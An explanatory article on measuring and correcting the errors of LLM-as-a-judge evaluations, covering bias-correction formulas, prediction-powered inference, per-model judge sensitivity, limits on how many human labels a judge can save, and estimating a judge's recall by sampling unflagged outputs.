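The judge's own figure of 30% is too low because the faulty answers it misses outnumber its false alarms. An imperfect judge can also overestimate the share of faulty answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. This judge would give a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. Because it overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, a real difference of 40 points appears as 24.

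In the example with 200 labels, though, the human labels alone already give the answer, since 80 of 200 is 40%. The judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. Standard large-sample formulas give these margins of error:

| Method | Estimated share of faulty answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 40% | ±6.8 points |
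| Correction formula | 40% | ±10.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% | ±5.8 points |

The judge's estimate alone looks very precise but is 10 points off. The correction formula removes this bias, but its estimate is less precise than one from simply counting the human labels, because the formula divides by 0.50, which doubles any error in the numerator.

The last method takes a weighted average of two estimates. The first is the rate counted from the human labels. The second is the judge's rate on all the answers plus the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample, and it gets more weight the better the judge's labels follow the human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the older formula from the two error rates and reports a comparison in which prediction-powered inference was more efficient.

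The older formula has the advantage that people can label one set of outputs and reuse the results for another. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the new set has a different share of faulty outputs, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

A judge's sensitivity often differs between systems because they make different kinds of errors. Suppose 40% of the answers from both system A and system B are faulty. The judge flags 60% of A's faulty answers but only 30% of B's, many of which are omissions. It also wrongly flags 10% of the sound answers from each system. A developer measures the judge's error rates on A and uses them for both systems.

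| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faulty answers | 40% | 40% |
| Share the judge flags | 30% | 18% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 40% | 16% |

The two systems are equally good, but B leads by 12 points in the judge's raw figures and by 24 after the correction. Uneven recall can reverse a ranking even without a correction, and applying the same correction to every system can make the wrong ranking look more certain.

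Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case in real data. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma's uncorrected score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

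Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, separately for each model being judged. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. Here it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge was almost guessing when it assessed Gemma. High overall accuracy can hide this problem because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge that accepts most answers looks accurate whenever most answers are right. If 95% are right, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate but scores 0 on Fiedler's check.

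Separate human labels for each model helped but did not solve the problem. Prediction-powered inference then correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real difference. The older formula with separate error rates gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. The judge did better on mathematics questions, and its quality did not differ clearly between the models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied.

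Running the judge on more answers can't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small human-labeled sample. The correction also carries over the labelers' mistakes. If they overlook a third of the faulty answers, the corrected estimate will be too low, because it reflects the share of answers they would have called faulty.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels. They measure the saving by how many human labels one would need without the judge to get an equally precise estimate. With unlimited free judgments, the best unbiased method multiplies the value of each human label by at most

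1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example with 10,000 answers, r² is about 0.29 and the factor is 1.4. The 200 labels, combined with the judge, are worth about 280.

Dorner and colleagues then consider a model whose share of correct answers is at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels. They prove that r² can't exceed 0.5 in this case, so the factor can't exceed 2. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it assesses.

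Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right and the judge's verdicts are also 90% correct. Out of 100 answers, the judge might reject 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 8 of the 90 right ones, so half of its rejections would be mistaken. Combining 100 human labels with this judge would be only as informative as having about 150 human labels alone.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2 in nearly every case and was often much lower. The main exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The limit also rises when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the factor can reach 4. Checking whether a translation kept every number may be that much easier than translating, but judging the tone of a literary translation probably isn't.

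Without human labels, a judge can be worst at ranking the models that are better than it. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. If the judge's answers serve as the key, each additional correct answer counts as a mistake, so the models are ranked in exactly the reverse order. For the same reason, a thorough rater loses points for finding errors that are missing from the gold annotation.

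### Checking what the judge did not flag

All these corrections need human labels for both the outputs the judge flagged and those it passed. Many audits cover only the flagged outputs, because checking them takes less time and finds more errors.

In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in the reasoning that a small model, Qwen3-8B, writes out before it translates. In one case, Qwen's reasoning rendered a chick's "down" as "plumilla", the Spanish word for a pen nib, and its translation used the same word. Three bilingual specialists each for Urdu and Spanish then checked the steps that GPT-5.2 had flagged in 30 examples.

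| | English–Urdu | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps | 189 | 58 |
| Confirmed as errors | 176 (93%) | 29 (50%) |
| Translations with a major error | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The judge was much more precise in Urdu, probably in part because Qwen made many more mistakes in that language, so a flag was more likely to mark a real one. But the specialists did not look for errors in the unflagged steps, so the judge's recall is unknown in both languages. The judge found 97% of the errors in the Spanish reasoning if there were 30 in all, but only 10% if there were 290, and the specialists' results would be the same in either case. Bao and Carpuat also kept a flag only if at least three of five runs of the judge agreed on it, which reduces false alarms but probably causes the judge to miss more errors.

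Checking only what a rater flagged cannot reveal what it missed. A second, independent audit of the same material reveals some of the misses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides, but it could not catch errors that both audits had missed. Adding more models as auditors helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The same paper cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

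People can estimate how many faulty outputs a judge missed by checking a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag. Suppose a judge flags 600 of 10,000 outputs, and people check 100 of those 600 and confirm that 70 are faulty. About 420 of the flagged outputs are then faulty. People also check 300 of the 9,400 unflagged outputs and find that 6, or 2%, are faulty, which suggests that the judge missed about 188.

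recall = 420 / (420 + 188) = 69%

This estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors. Given sampling error alone, the true recall could be anywhere from about 51% to 86%. Even if the 300 outputs had contained no errors, up to 1% of the unflagged outputs could still be faulty, and recall could be as low as 82%.

The people who check the sample miss errors too. If they find only 60% of the faulty outputs among the unflagged ones, the sample contained about 10 faulty outputs rather than the 6 they found. The judge then missed about 313 faulty outputs instead of 188, and its recall is 57%. Planting some errors of known kinds in the sample would show roughly how much the checkers overlook.
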